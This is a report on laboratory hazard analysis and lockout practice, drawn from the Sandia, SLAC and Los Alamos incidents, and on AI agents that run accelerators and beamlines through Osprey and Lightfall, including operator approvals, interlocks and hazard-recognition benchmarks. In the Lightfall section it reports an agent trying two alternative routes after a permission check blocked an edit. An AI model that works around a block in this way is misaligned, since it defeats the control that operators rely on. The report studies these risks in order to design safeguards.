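No one at DOE's sites had a recorded dose above 2 rem in 2024, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Occupational Radiation Exposure Monitoring for CY 2024* (2026), so the workers' recorded doses for the year were below the legal limit of 5 rem. The limit in question may therefore have been a lower one, or a dosimeter on a wall may have recorded more than any person received, since people move around.

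On 12 December 2024, DOE told NTESS that it would investigate possible violations of nuclear safety requirements related to the exposure (Department of Energy, *Notice of Intent to Investigate, National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia*, 2024). On 16 October 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for Sandia, issued a preliminary notice of violation alleging breaches of 10 CFR Part 835 (Occupational Health & Safety, *Nuclear Agency Issues Preliminary Notice Over Unplanned Radiation Doses to Lab Workers*, 2026).

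A preliminary notice is an allegation. Under the worker safety rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *Preliminary notice of violation*), DOE can issue one when it has a "reasonable basis to believe" that a contractor broke a requirement, and the contractor must reply in writing. The nuclear safety rules that apply to the Sandia case have a similar procedure. NTESS's best-documented response is its analysis of the dosimeters.

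At Sandia, the assumption that people outside the boundary would be safe failed, but the reason is less clear. The shot may have produced more neutrons than expected, or the neutrons may have travelled farther. At another Sandia building, Ward and Kaspar (2018), in *Neutron and Gamma Radiation Monitoring at The Ion Beam Laboratory, Building 720*, measured radiation from the same fusion reaction. The room had thick concrete walls but no shielding in its ceiling, and the radiation outside appeared to be skyshine, which leaves through the roof and scatters back down off the air. An analyst who considered only the walls would underestimate the dose outside, though nobody has shown that this happened at the Z machine.

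### Three ways a hazard analysis can miss

A written procedure, training and a review of the new vial might well have prevented the accident at Oak Ridge. Sandia already had approved plans and a boundary, and its staff apparently followed them. More approvals would have helped there only if a reviewer had questioned the calculation behind the boundary.

The two accidents need different remedies because their hazard analyses failed in different ways. An analyst can omit a hazard, list it but wrongly dismiss it, or base its controls on a false assumption.

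#### A hazard nobody listed

The burst vial at Oak Ridge may belong here, though UT-Battelle's safety summary leaves some doubt. If gas generation was not among the credible hazards, either nobody had thought of it or someone had and judged it not credible.

A clearer case is an explosion at Texas Tech University in January 2010, which the Department of Energy presented to its own laboratories as a warning. An explosive nickel compound detonated while a graduate student was breaking up clumps of it with a pestle. The student lost three fingers and injured an eye. The university's safety plan required a hazard determination for work with toxic chemicals and carcinogens but not for explosives, so a researcher could have followed the plan without writing down that the compound might explode.

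The professors had a limit of 100 milligrams, but they had told only some of the students and had not written it down. The two students made 10 grams, a hundred times the limit. They saw no need to ask first, because no rule required approval before changing an experimental variable. In 2007, another student in the same group had accidentally made more than 30 grams of an energetic material, and nobody had reported it outside the group.

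More careful analysis can identify more of the hazards in experimental work but never all of them, because new materials and conditions can behave in ways nobody has seen. Physical distance, vented containers and limits on quantity reduce the harm from a reaction even if nobody predicted it. If the Texas Tech students had kept to 100 milligrams, an explosion would have been much smaller, whatever they believed about the compound.

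For an AI agent, such limits must also be explicit, because a limit known to only some of the people in a group may never reach it. The authorized limits should include container type. An agent planning work for a robot might well choose capped vials, because they are easy for a gripper to handle and keep solvent from evaporating. If its limits covered only chemicals, volumes and temperatures, it could repeat the Oak Ridge change without exceeding any of them.

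#### A hazard listed and dismissed

According to the Department of Energy (DOE), staff at Los Alamos discovered plutonium-238 outside a supposedly sealed source on 8 May 2024, and some of them were contaminated. The hazard was well known, but DOE's *Enforcement Letter, Triad National Security, LLC* (2026) describes weaknesses in the laboratory's process for excluding sealed sources from a building's inventory when it set the building's hazard category.

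The exclusion is sensible because a strong, intact capsule keeps its contents from spreading in an accident, so analysts need not count them as material that could escape. But the inventory helps determine whether a building needs a safety basis. Wrongly excluding a source may therefore exempt the building from the closer analysis that would have exposed the mistake.

A hazard analysis has to dismiss some hazards, because one that treated every conceivable event as credible would be so long that readers would struggle to find the important parts. A dismissal becomes a problem when it stays in the analysis after the reason for it no longer holds. The entry "Pressure build-up: not credible" could have been correct for the Oak Ridge beakers, but it would have become false when someone put a cap on the container.

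As a remedy, we propose recording each dismissed hazard with the condition that justifies dismissing it, such as "Pressure build-up: not credible while the container is open to the hood." A proposal to use a sealed vial would then contradict the written record. If the conditions were recorded, software could check for such contradictions whenever an agent changed a procedure. The section on hazard analysis covers how well language models find hazards that are missing altogether.

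#### A hazard controlled on a false assumption

Sandia's staff knew that neutrons were dangerous and had a control for them. A team at the Special Technologies Laboratory, part of the Nevada National Security Sites, also had a control for a known hazard when it detonated a small explosive indoors on 2 June 2023. The team placed the explosive inside a clear polycarbonate vessel designed to contain the blast. According to the Department of Energy, the planned detonation destroyed the vessel and slightly damaged other items in the room.

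This failure is hard to spot on paper because the analysis looks complete. It lists the hazard and a control for it, and a manager has approved both. A reviewer has to ask how the analyst chose the strength of the vessel or the distance to the boundary, and what would happen if that estimate were wrong.

In an experiment, a safety estimate often depends on the result that the researchers want to measure. Physicists fire a tritium shot partly to learn how many neutrons it will produce, but they need an estimate of that number beforehand to decide where people may stand. They could assume the worst case, in which every tritium atom produces one neutron, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ neutrons per microgram. A boundary based on that number would be safe but far larger than necessary, since only a tiny fraction of the atoms fuse in practice. Most laboratories will instead add a margin to a prediction, and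 the margin has to reflect how uncertain the prediction is.

Software that chooses experiments can make this harder. In a self-driving laboratory, automated equipment works with software that picks the next experiment from earlier results. Such software often favours uncertain conditions, because they teach it the most. One common rule scores each candidate experiment as

score = μ + 2σ

where μ is the predicted result and σ is the uncertainty of the prediction.

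In an example with invented numbers, one experiment has a predicted neutron output of 10 units with an uncertainty of 1, so it scores 12. A second has a predicted output of 9 units with an uncertainty of 4, so it scores 17, and the software chooses it. If the boundary protects people up to 14 units and the errors are normally distributed, the first experiment has almost no chance of exceeding that level, while the second has about an 11% chance, even though its predicted output is lower.

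A laboratory could make the software reject any experiment with too high a chance of exceeding the boundary. That would help if the uncertainty estimates were reliable, but they are least reliable when the model leaves out part of the physics, such as neutrons scattering off the air above an unshielded roof. The software would then report a small uncertainty around the wrong answer.

Measurements outside the barrier check the model's predictions independently. Sandia found its problem because it had placed dosimeters where it expected people to be safe. Differences from the prediction can be informative even when nobody exceeds a legal limit. For example, DOE's reporting criteria in 2018 covered a single effective dose 100 millirem (0.1 rem) above the expected one, as the Los Alamos occurrence report *Pu238 Intake during Glovebox Counterbalance Door Maintenance* (2018) shows. For experiments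 run by an agent, a laboratory could similarly require a person to review any large difference from the predicted pressure, temperature or gas flow before the next run.

It would also have to leave enough time for the review. Five weeks passed between Sandia's second and third tritium shots, long enough to compare the dosimeter readings with the predictions. An agent could start its next experiment within seconds, before anyone had collected the dosimeters from the last one.

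## The 2022 electrical shock at SLAC and the locking-out of energy sources

The boundary at Sandia kept people away from a running machine, but people who repair a machine have to touch it, so they need to know that it is off and will stay off. On 27 December 2022, an electrician at SLAC with more than twenty years of experience reached into a cubicle of high-voltage switchgear, the cabinets of breakers that distribute a site's power. The crew believed the equipment had no power, but part of it was still connected to a 12,470-volt supply.

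The electrician was holding the grounded metal frame with one hand and lifting an insulating cover with the other, so the current crossed the chest. It made the muscles contract, so the electrician could not let go. A colleague grabbed the tail of the electrician's raincoat and pulled. The electrician survived with severe injuries to the hands and face.

### The supply that stayed on

The crew was preparing two substations, in buildings 626 and 522, for maintenance due every five years. According to *Electrocution Hazard* (2025), the Department of Energy's synopsis of the Accident Investigation Board's report, the switchgear in building 626 had two power sources. One ran through breaker 75 at the main substation, which also fed building 522.

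In the previous five-year cycle, the laboratory had cut all power to the switchgear in building 626. This time few workers were available over the holidays, and some critical equipment could not be without power for long, so planners split the job. The crew would first isolate part of building 626 and connect temporary generators, then open breaker 75 later in the day. The Department of Energy's enforcement investigation found that none of the work documents mentioned that this left the substation partly live.

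The building's main breaker, number 342, received power from breaker 75 on its upstream side and passed it on from its downstream side. When the crew opened breaker 342, everything downstream lost power, but the upstream terminals in the rear of the cubicle stayed live. Similarly, turning off a household light switch leaves one of the wires behind it live.

### How the crew concluded that it was dead

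The lights in building 626 went out, and the crew took this as a sign that the switchgear was off. In building 522, two other electricians saw their lights go out for a few seconds and come back. One of them radioed to ask why and was told that this was normal for an automatic switch. Then an electrician in building 626 noticed that the warning label on breaker 342 listed breaker 75 as a source, and mentioned it to the colleague who was later injured. The colleague did not respond, and they did not discuss it again.

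The colleague then tested a 120-volt wall socket and found no voltage. The reading was correct, but the socket was downstream of breaker 342, so it would have been dead whether or not breaker 75 was on.

Next, the same electrician disconnected the batteries that powered the switchgear's controls, to keep them from draining. The work plan did not include this step. Disconnecting the batteries turned off the meters and indicator lights on the front of the cabinets, which had been the last visible sign of the live supply. The crew took a morning break and did not test again when they returned. According to the Department of Energy, a test at that point would have been enough to detect the second source.

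The crew had poor documents to work from. The isolation plan called for a zero-voltage test at breaker 342, which was still live. One switching order included a step to disconnect a breaker that someone had removed months earlier. The drawing posted in building 626 showed no connection to the main substation, and most workers had stopped trusting such drawings. The label that correctly named breaker 75 understated the danger zone for an arc flash, an explosive electrical discharge through air. It gave a distance of 64 inches (1.6 metres), but SLAC later calculated 59 feet (18 metres).

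Workers had also told managers that some insulating covers were too tight to lift with an insulated tool, so people lifted them by hand. The workers had recommended equipment that would avoid this. The Department of Energy cited Stanford, which runs SLAC, for failing to act on their recommendation.

### Many signatures

Many people had approved the job. According to SLAC's *IR2 Electrical Arc Flash Injury Incident* (2023), the laboratory's first report on the accident, a group leader, an engineer and the electricians had walked the site. The group leader and the engineer signed the plan, two shop supervisors authorized it, and the building managers released it. The electricians then signed to confirm that they understood it.

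The Department of Energy found that these reviews had missed errors, skipped steps and inconsistencies. SLAC had also rated the job "yellow", its middle risk category, although it met the threshold for "red", under which a safety coordinator would have reviewed an additional plan. Two of the electricians were overdue for training. Two people were named as lead worker, and the lead role for one of the lockout permits passed from one to the other during the day.

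SLAC first reported that there had been an arc flash during a voltage test and that the electrician had gone to the live side "for reasons not yet understood". The board later established that the injury was a shock from direct contact. The isolation plan also helps explain the choice of breaker 342.

The board found weaknesses in all five ISM functions and issued sixteen judgments of need. DOE's enforcement office judged that Stanford's corrective actions appeared to address all sixteen. It proposed no fine, because DOE had already withheld $801,050 of Stanford's fee for the year, partly over this accident.

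SLAC had warnings before the accident. It recorded 18 reportable incidents in the preceding year, up from three in the previous two years combined. About two months before the shock, it analysed these along with four lesser incidents and found that 12 of the 22 involved gaps in the control of hazardous energy. SLAC's electrical safety committee had not met since 2010. Physics Today's *After serious accident, SLAC experiments remain shut down* (2005) reported that an earlier electrical accident, in October 2004, had severely injured a subcontractor's electrician and shut down every accelerator at the laboratory.

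### Lockout, step by step

Lockout means putting a lock on the device that cuts off a source of energy, so that nobody can turn it back on while someone is exposed. Tagout means attaching a tag that warns people not to turn the energy back on but does not physically prevent them from doing so.

Suppose that a technician has to replace a leaking seal on an automated chemical reactor. The reactor has a mains-powered heater and a supply of pressurized nitrogen, and a robot arm loads it. Under SLAC's *Control of Hazardous Energy Quick Start Summary* (2026) and the detailed requirements published with it, the job would go roughly like this:

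1. **Identify every energy source.** The technician lists the mains supply, the nitrogen, the hot liquid and the raised arm, which could fall. SLAC always requires lockout for electricity of at least 50 volts and 5 milliamps, and for liquids above 52 °C. It sets no threshold for gas pressure or moving parts, so someone has to judge each case.
2. **Isolate each source.** After warning everyone affected, the technician shuts the reactor down, opens its disconnect switch and closes the nitrogen valve. Both devices physically block energy. Push buttons and selector switches do not qualify, because they act only on the control circuit.
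3. **Lock each device.** The technician fits a red padlock that has a single key, keeps the key, and adds a tag with a name and contact details. SLAC's suggested wordings for the tag include "MY LIFE IS ON THE LINE".
4. **Release stored energy.** The technician vents the nitrogen and locks the vent open so that pressure cannot build up again, lowers the arm, lets the liquid cool, and discharges any capacitors.
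5. **Test that it is dead.** The technician tries to start the reactor with its normal controls, then returns them to "off". A qualified electrical worker measures the voltage on every part that someone might touch.

The national electrical safety standard, NFPA 70E, requires the tester to check the meter on a known live source before and after the measurement, because a broken meter also reads zero. Electrical workers treat the equipment as live until the test is complete. SLAC's *Zero-voltage Verification Procedure* (2026) requires them to put on protective equipment before they switch anything off. The injured electrician was wearing much lighter clothing than SLAC's policy required for high-voltage work in a substation.

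If a device cannot be locked, SLAC allows a tag instead, but only with at least one further measure, such as removing a fuse.

NFPA 70E also requires a new test whenever workers have left the job unattended. SLAC's electrical safety manual already contained this rule in 2022, but its lockout programme left periodic retesting to the electricians' discretion, and DOE criticized it for that. The lockout requirements that took effect in August 2026 still say only that electrical workers "should" retest after a pause. What happened after the morning break would easily justify a stronger word.

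### Why the lock belongs to the person at risk

People working inside the machine know when they are clear of the equipment. If the system's operator locked everything and kept the keys, the procedure would be simpler, but the operator would have to find out when each person was clear.

SLAC does not allow anyone to work under another worker's lock. On a large job, a lead worker or operations group locks each breaker and valve and puts the keys in a box. Each person then hangs a personal padlock on the box. The box cannot open until the last person has removed their lock, so nobody needs an accurate head count.

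In an example with invented numbers, an operator's record is right about any one person 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. With ten people at work, there is about a 10% chance that the record is wrong about at least one of them. If each of the ten has their own padlock on the machine, a mistake in the record cannot restart it.

If someone goes home with the key to their personal lock, the equipment stays off. SLAC lets a supervisor approve cutting the lock, but first somebody must confirm that its owner is off site, make all reasonable efforts to contact them, record the reasons for cutting it and determine that it is safe to restore power. Somebody must also tell the owner that the lock was removed before the owner resumes work.

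A personal lock also protects only against energy sources that someone has found. The SLAC crew had locked breaker 342, which stayed open throughout, but the current came from breaker 75, which nobody had locked. The rules require a test as well as a lock because the test can reveal a source that nobody knew about.

### When software can energize the equipment

Lockout is routine at facilities where software already sends commands. Berkeley Lab's *QEW 1 / 2 / 3 Job Safety Plan* (2026) covers the lockout of a high-voltage modulator at the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility that also uses an AI agent. The plan includes a zero-voltage test and a standby person. Neither the plan nor SLAC's rules address agents, so the points below are inferences from the lockout rules, and no one is known to have tested them on agent-run equipment.

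A status flag should not replace a lock in protecting a technician who is working on the reactor. A control system might mark the reactor as "under maintenance", and a well-behaved agent would leave it alone, but another program could clear the flag or never check it. The flag is closest to what SLAC's rules call an administrative lock, which can be any colour except red and may have several keys. During a long shutdown in 2026, SLAC used these locks on the valves of its helium tanks to prevent accidental releases and save gas. When people had to work on the piping, they added red locks to the same valves. Like an administrative lock, a maintenance flag is still useful for operations, such as keeping an agent from scheduling experiments on a missing instrument.

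Since August 2026, SLAC has allowed engineered safety systems, including programmable controllers, to replace locks in some cases. The hazard must have an approved risk assessment, and the system must be under strict configuration control and undergo rigorous routine testing. SLAC notes that this may be safer than using padlocks because people have fewer steps to get wrong. An agent's ordinary control software would not meet these conditions, but a separate safety controller might, as long as the agent could not change its program or settings.

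**The agent's record may be wrong or out of date.** Before starting a reactor, an agent might check the door system and see the room listed as empty. But a technician may have followed a colleague in without scanning a badge, or may walk in just after the check. More frequent checks reduce the time in which someone can enter unnoticed, but don't eliminate it.

Human workers made the same kind of mistake at Los Alamos in May 2015, while maintaining three switchgear cubicles over two days. Two of the cubicles were live again before the second day, according to *LANL Arc Flash Burn Incident Report Released July 9, 2015* (2015) by e-Hazard, a safety training firm. A worker entered one of them and sprayed cleaning fluid near a live conductor. The spray gave the current a path to the grounded enclosure, causing an arc flash that affected nine employees and put two in hospital (Department of Energy,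 2015).

Missing data can mislead an agent too. At SLAC, the indicator lights went dark because someone had disconnected their batteries, but the supply was still on. Software can make the same mistake if it records a zero when a sensor loses power. It should record "unknown" instead, and an agent should never treat that value as meaning that the equipment is off.

**Equipment must be physically cut off from remote commands while someone works on it.** The technician needs a locked disconnect between the equipment and its power, at a point that no software can operate. Pausing the agent is not enough, because a scheduler, a second agent or a researcher at home could still start the reactor. For a small benchtop instrument, unplugging it can be enough. SLAC exempts such work from lockout if the instrument has one energy source and no stored energy, and the plug stays under the worker's exclusive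 control. An instrument with a backup battery or a compressed air line would not qualify.

Laboratories should also reconsider whether small jobs, such as clearing a jammed vial, need lockout. SLAC exempts minor, routine servicing during normal operation if other measures protect the worker effectively. When people run a machine by hand, the person clearing the jam is often the one who would press "start". When an agent runs the machine, the agent starts it instead, so a measure that relied on the worker controlling the start would no longer be effective.

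**Testing and restarting need to include the software channel the agent uses.** On agent-run equipment, that channel is one of the "normal controls," so the technician should send a start command through it and confirm that nothing moves. The meter is still necessary because a network fault could also keep the command from working.

Before restoring power, SLAC's workers check that everyone is clear and that the controls are in the "off" position. For an agent, the check of the controls would have to include its queue of pending commands. Otherwise, when power returns, the reactor could carry out a command from that morning while the technician is still packing up the tools.

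An agent could help with the planning, and might well have noticed that SLAC's isolation plan called for a zero-voltage test on a breaker that the schedule left live. But if it had relied on the drawing posted in building 626, it would have missed breaker 75. Someone still has to go to the equipment, read the label and test the part they are about to touch.

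## AI agents at accelerators and X-ray beamlines

At the Advanced Light Source (ALS) at Berkeley Lab, workers lock out high-voltage equipment by hand, and an AI agent can move magnets in the accelerator. Electrons circling in the accelerator's ring give off X-rays for more than 40 beamlines, the experimental stations around the ring. Losing the electron beam usually stops work at all of these beamlines for at least half an hour, and sometimes for several hours.

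Staff run the ring through EPICS, control software that many accelerators use. Everything that EPICS can read or set has a named entry called a process variable, and the ALS has more than 230,000 of them. An operator who wants to try something unusual has to find the right entries, look up past values and write a script. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) describes the Accelerator Assistant, which does this from a plain-language request.

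### From a plain request to magnet commands

The main example involves undulators, rows of magnets above and below the electron beam that make it wiggle and emit X-rays. Narrowing the gap between the rows strengthens the magnetic field, which also affects how the beam behaves in the rest of the ring. A user asked the Accelerator Assistant, in four sentences, to find each undulator's widest and narrowest gap over the last three days, move the gap from one to the other and back in 30 steps each way, and plot the beam's vertical size. The plot would show whether that size depended on which way the magnets had been moving.

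The request became machine commands in roughly this order:

1. The system condenses the conversation into a short description of the task.
2. A language model checks each available tool and keeps only the relevant ones.
3. The model writes a complete plan before using any tool. Here the plan was to work out the dates, find the variables, fetch past data, analyse them, run the scan and draw the plots.
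4. A search tool turns phrases such as "beam size" into exact variable names. It covers about 10,000 key variables.
5. The model writes a script in stages: an outline, then the form that the results should take, then the shortest code that would produce them. Other software checks the code without running it.
6. An operator approves the script if it can change anything on the machine.
7. The script runs in an isolated software environment and sends its commands through EPICS. The system keeps the code, the logs and the results.

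The Accelerator Assistant wrote separate scripts to find the range of each gap, run the scan and plot the results. Only the scan needed an operator's approval, because the other two scripts just read and analysed data. The measurement showed no significant difference between opening and closing the gaps.

One approval can cover many commands. The user had asked for a five-second wait after each movement and then five readings, which take about another second. At 60 movements per undulator, each undulator takes about six minutes. The whole measurement took about an hour, so a single script could have moved magnets around 600 times. The operator can't sensibly approve that many movements one by one, so they have to judge the script from its loop and its limits.

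The limits in this experiment were well chosen because they kept each undulator within gaps it had used in the previous three days. But the script took those limits from archived readings. If a sensor had lost power during those days and the archive had recorded a zero, the script would have taken zero as the narrowest gap. An operator who looked at the limits would probably notice. Facilities can also set fixed limits for each variable, which would block the command even if the operator missed the error.

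### How much time the agent saved

Hellert and colleagues report that preparation fell from several hours to a few minutes, a reduction of two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold. That figure is generous and comes from one task. A drop from three hours to three minutes would be a sixtyfold reduction, and *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) puts manual preparation for such tasks at only "a couple of hours".

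The measurement takes about an hour whether a person or an agent writes the script. If preparing it by hand takes three hours, the agent shortens the job from four hours to just over one. That is still very useful, especially for experiments too rare to justify dedicated software.

The time saved also depends on how carefully someone checks the script. If an operator spent 20 minutes reading it, preparation would be about eight times faster than by hand. A laboratory that planned its shifts around the hundredfold speedup would leave the operator almost no time to check the script.

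### Osprey and the Genesis Mission

The Accelerator Assistant runs on Osprey, a general framework for agents that work with control systems. Osprey produces a complete plan before anything runs, and an operator can approve, edit or reject each step, much as a supervisor reviews a written procedure. Many other agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, so nobody can review a complete plan in advance. If a step fails, Osprey may make a new plan. Change control would require a new review if a person changed an approved procedure halfway through, and it makes sense to require one when an agent does the same.

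Osprey's settings determine how much the operator reviews. During a session, an operator can type a command to turn on plan review or change which actions need approval. Osprey can also run without any approvals. The ALS chose to require approval for every script that writes to the control system.

The Advanced Photon Source (APS), at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, also uses Osprey, but mostly to read data. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searched two years of archived records to find which beam position monitors failed most often. When an agent acts on the accelerator, it does so to make a well-defined measurement, such as beam quality near the electron source. For that measurement, the agent selects the configuration for an existing routine and runs it. Osprey checks any write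 against a list of permitted variables and their limits.

Existing routines are less flexible than new scripts, and the undulator experiment could not have relied on one because nobody had written a routine for it. But experts can check a routine thoroughly once, while each new script must be checked. The APS approach therefore seems better for frequent measurements and the ALS approach for rare ones. Neither fully handles several agents at once, and Osprey does not yet resolve conflicts between agents that need the same part of the accelerator.

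Osprey is spreading partly because of the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led programme to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. The White House announced the programme in November 2025 (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). Under it, seven national laboratories are jointly developing AI for accelerators. Berkeley Lab's *The Multi-Office Particle Accelerator Team* reports that Osprey now runs at eight DOE accelerator facilities and describes this as a step toward "autonomous operation".

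Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports that by early June 2026 the Genesis Mission had attracted more than 5,000 proposals from universities and scientific institutions, and DOE had agreed to a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads the programme, said it still needed more research funding from Congress and a law to make it last. In November, Zhang reports, Gil disputed claims that DOE was diverting research money to the programme.

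A programme that aims to double productivity may create pressure to speed up approvals. Once an agent can prepare an experiment in minutes, waiting for an operator's approval could easily become the slowest step.

### Lightfall's prompts and logbook

Lightfall is a control platform for beamlines with a built-in language model. Its developers have been testing it since early 2026 at COSMIC-Scattering, a beamline station at the ALS (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, *Lightfall*, 2026). The agent uses the same interface as the buttons on the screen, so it can read detectors, move motors and start scans.

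On 19 May 2026, a scientist asked the agent to measure the current from a detector while moving two motors, each over a range from 0 to 5. The agent set up the experiment and handed it to another program, which took ten starting measurements within those ranges and then repeatedly chose the next position where its predictions were least certain.

Lightfall shows the operator a yes-or-no question in the chat before some high-stakes actions, such as moving a motor farther than a set distance or aborting a scan in a way that resets it. The distance is adjustable, but setting it too short may produce so many prompts that operators stop reading them, and setting it too long may let a harmful move go ahead without a prompt. An agent could also cover a long distance in several short moves, so the software would need to add them up.

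Lightfall records every action by the agent in the beamline's logbook, with the settings used and the identity of the logged-in person who triggered it, so staff can reconstruct a session without relying on memory. This meets part of what DOE asks of operators' logs at nuclear facilities, although logging a wrong command does not correct it.

The agent can also build new control panels. On 4 May 2026, a scientist asked for a panel to move samples between two vacuum chambers, and the agent had to match the scientist's names for the motors with the names in the control system. It marked one match as uncertain, but it also connected the label "LL Z" to the wrong device without marking that match. The scientist noticed and corrected both.

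If nobody had noticed the wrong label, someone could later have pressed a button for one motor and moved another. A confirmation prompt might not have helped, because it could have shown the same label. The logbook would have recorded which device moved, but only afterward.

Later in that session, the agent tried to rename a label, and a permission check blocked the edit. The agent tried two other ways to make the change. Lightfall blocked both, and the agent stopped and asked the user what to do. The change was minor, and the agent may have treated the first refusal as a technical fault, but the episode shows why a block has to cover every route to an action. The work authorization section discusses such permission systems in more detail.

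Pandolfi and colleagues write that the agent and its tools are "not part of the equipment- or personnel-safety envelope". The prompts and logbook reduce mistakes and help staff trace them afterwards, while device controllers and separate safety hardware protect people and equipment. The developers also acknowledge that they do not yet have a policy, tested against deliberately misleading requests, for when the agent could work unattended.

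### Fermilab's rule for language models

Fermilab has been more cautious. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (Miceli, Gottschalk et al., March 2026) advises staff to treat everything a language model produces as a suggestion that needs human oversight and testing, and to put model-written code through version control and peer review. It recommends using models to support daily work but advises against relying on them as autonomous agents.

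A script at the ALS is also only a suggestion until an operator approves it, so the main difference between the two laboratories is in how they review code. An operator at the ALS can approve a script and have it running within minutes. Peer review at the other laboratory brings in someone who knows the code, but it may take longer than writing the script by hand. That wait is worthwhile for software that staff will use for years, but it could cancel most of the benefit of using an agent for a measurement that runs once.

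Fermilab's caution is also specific to language models. Miceli and colleagues want the control system to support other kinds of machine learning, including controllers that respond in less than 10 microseconds, too fast for anyone to approve each action. Engineers can test such a controller in advance because it does one narrow job, whereas a language model may get a request that nobody has tested.

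Fermilab is also one of the seven laboratories developing AI for accelerators under the Genesis Mission. Fermilab says its test accelerator, FAST/IOTA, will be one of the testbeds. Trying agents there first is sensible because a mistake would not interrupt the beams for the laboratory's neutrino experiments.

Both approaches depend on a person noticing the mistake. Reviewers of an agent's scripts will miss things, particularly if most of the scripts they see are correct. The many people who signed off on the switchgear job at SLAC also missed things.

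### Protection that does not depend on the agent

Du and colleagues recommend treating an agent as a "fallible operator". Instructions in its prompt cannot enforce a limit, because the model may misread or misapply them. Wherever possible, the equipment's own controllers or the control system should therefore enforce limits on movement, speed and exposure. Otherwise, conventional software between the agent and the equipment should enforce them.

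Suppose an agent confuses two units and tells a detector to move to 120 millimetres, when it would hit the sample chamber at 100. The program that passes on the command can compare the number with a limit of 95 and refuse it. If that program has a bug, the motor's controller can refuse the command using its own limit. If someone has set that limit wrongly, the moving detector reaches a switch that cuts power to the motor. All three safeguards work the same way whether the command came from an agent or a person.

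Radiation protection is usually even more separate from the ordinary control system. Many X-ray beamlines pass through a shielded room called a hutch. An interlock keeps the beam's shutter closed until someone has searched the hutch and locked the door, and it closes the shutter again if the door opens. The ordinary control system can request that the shutter open but cannot override the interlock, so an agent that uses the control system cannot override it either.

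With this arrangement, a laboratory can rely on the protection without first determining how reliable the language model is, and it can replace the model without redesigning the interlock. The Accelerator Assistant can use a model running at the laboratory or one of several commercial models, and the same limits should apply to the consequences of a wrong command from any of them.

A laboratory could judge whether a safeguard is independent by asking whether a change to the agent, or a change made by the agent, could weaken it. Du and colleagues suggest a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system that is read-only except for particular variables that staff open for writing. Changing the agent's code would not open any others. Lightfall's prompts are less independent because the agent can write code and load it into the application that displays them, which is a good reason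 not to count them as safety equipment.

A safeguard also stops only the commands that pass through it. BAIT MCP, a program that connects agents to beamline equipment at the APS, sends commands to a queue that runs one operation at a time and rejects an agent's attempt to move a motor during a scan. But the queue cannot block a second program with its own connection or an operator who moves the motor by hand. BAIT MCP also has no approval step, because its designers expect the software running the agent to provide one. If that software does not, Du and colleagues warn, it "will actuate hardware without review". Dozens of APS beamlines share the structure that BAIT MCP was built for, so the same omission could recur at many of them.

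Independent protection may not prevent disruption even when it works. If a bad magnet setting makes the electron beam unstable, automatic systems may shut the beam off before it damages anything, but that would stop more than 40 beamlines.

### What an interlock cannot detect

An interlock responds to a measurement or a switch, so it can stop only dangerous conditions that someone foresaw and a sensor can detect. The table lists hypothetical commands that an agent might send by mistake at a beamline.

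| Command | What would stop it |
|---|---|
| Drive a detector past the end of its track | The motor controller or a limit switch |
| Open the X-ray shutter with the hutch door open | The radiation interlock |
| Move a motor during a scan, through the queue | The queue |
| Move a motor during a scan, through a separate connection | Only a lock that covers every connection |
| Move two motors into each other, each within its own range | Only a rule about that combination of positions |
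| Move the wrong motor a short distance within its range | Probably nothing |
| Heat a mixture of nitrate salt and starch to a temperature the furnace allows | Probably nothing, until it reacts |

The temperature limit on the furnace in the last row is there to protect the furnace. A sample could still be dangerous at that temperature, depending on its contents, which a thermometer does not measure. Beamline users bring many kinds of samples, and some beamlines prepare samples automatically. At one APS beamline, the software for automated experiments already links a wet-chemistry platform, a sample-handling robot and the X-ray measurement.

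The wheat-based cat litter and nitrate salts at Los Alamos were a mixture of this kind. An agent controlling a robot could have packed them without exceeding a limit on volume, temperature or position.

More sensors would help with some unexpected reactions. A pressure relief valve opens whether the pressure comes from a broken regulator or an unforeseen reaction, so engineers need to anticipate only the pressure, not its cause. Gas detectors are useful for the same reason.

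Interlocks work best when the reaction happens while the material is still in the equipment. The Los Alamos drum was at a different site by the time it burst, so no interlock on the glovebox could have stopped it. To prevent the accident, someone would have had to recognize from the list of ingredients that they should not go into the same drum.

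## Hazard analysis when an AI agent writes the procedure

Under ISM, someone should notice during the hazard analysis that a list of ingredients is dangerous. When an agent writes the procedure, the laboratory could let the same agent write the hazard analysis, have a second model review it, or turn the analysis into limits that ordinary software enforces. The first two options depend on how well language models recognize laboratory hazards.

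### How well models recognize laboratory hazards

LabSafety Bench, which first appeared in 2024, tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. The scenarios include 3,128 open-ended tasks, such as listing the hazards in an experiment or predicting what a mistake would cause. The best commercial models did well on the multiple-choice questions, but no model scored above 70% at identifying hazards in the open-ended tasks. Multiple choice is easier because one of the options names the hazard, and a researcher planning a real experiment has no list of options to choose from.

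Those models were from roughly the same generation as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models, some of them newer, on 164 tasks for a laboratory robot. Each model received images from the robot's cameras at a workbench, fume hood or sink. It had to list what was unsafe, explain what could go wrong and plan the robot's actions. For the most dangerous tasks, the correct plan was to refuse.

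| | Multiple choice | Open-ended safety score | Danger underestimated, riskier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7% | 28.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 32.9% |

GPT-5.2 came out about a year and a half after GPT-4o and scored 12 points higher on the open-ended tasks. Models have improved again since Sun and colleagues ran their tests, so the gap between models and people may now be much smaller.

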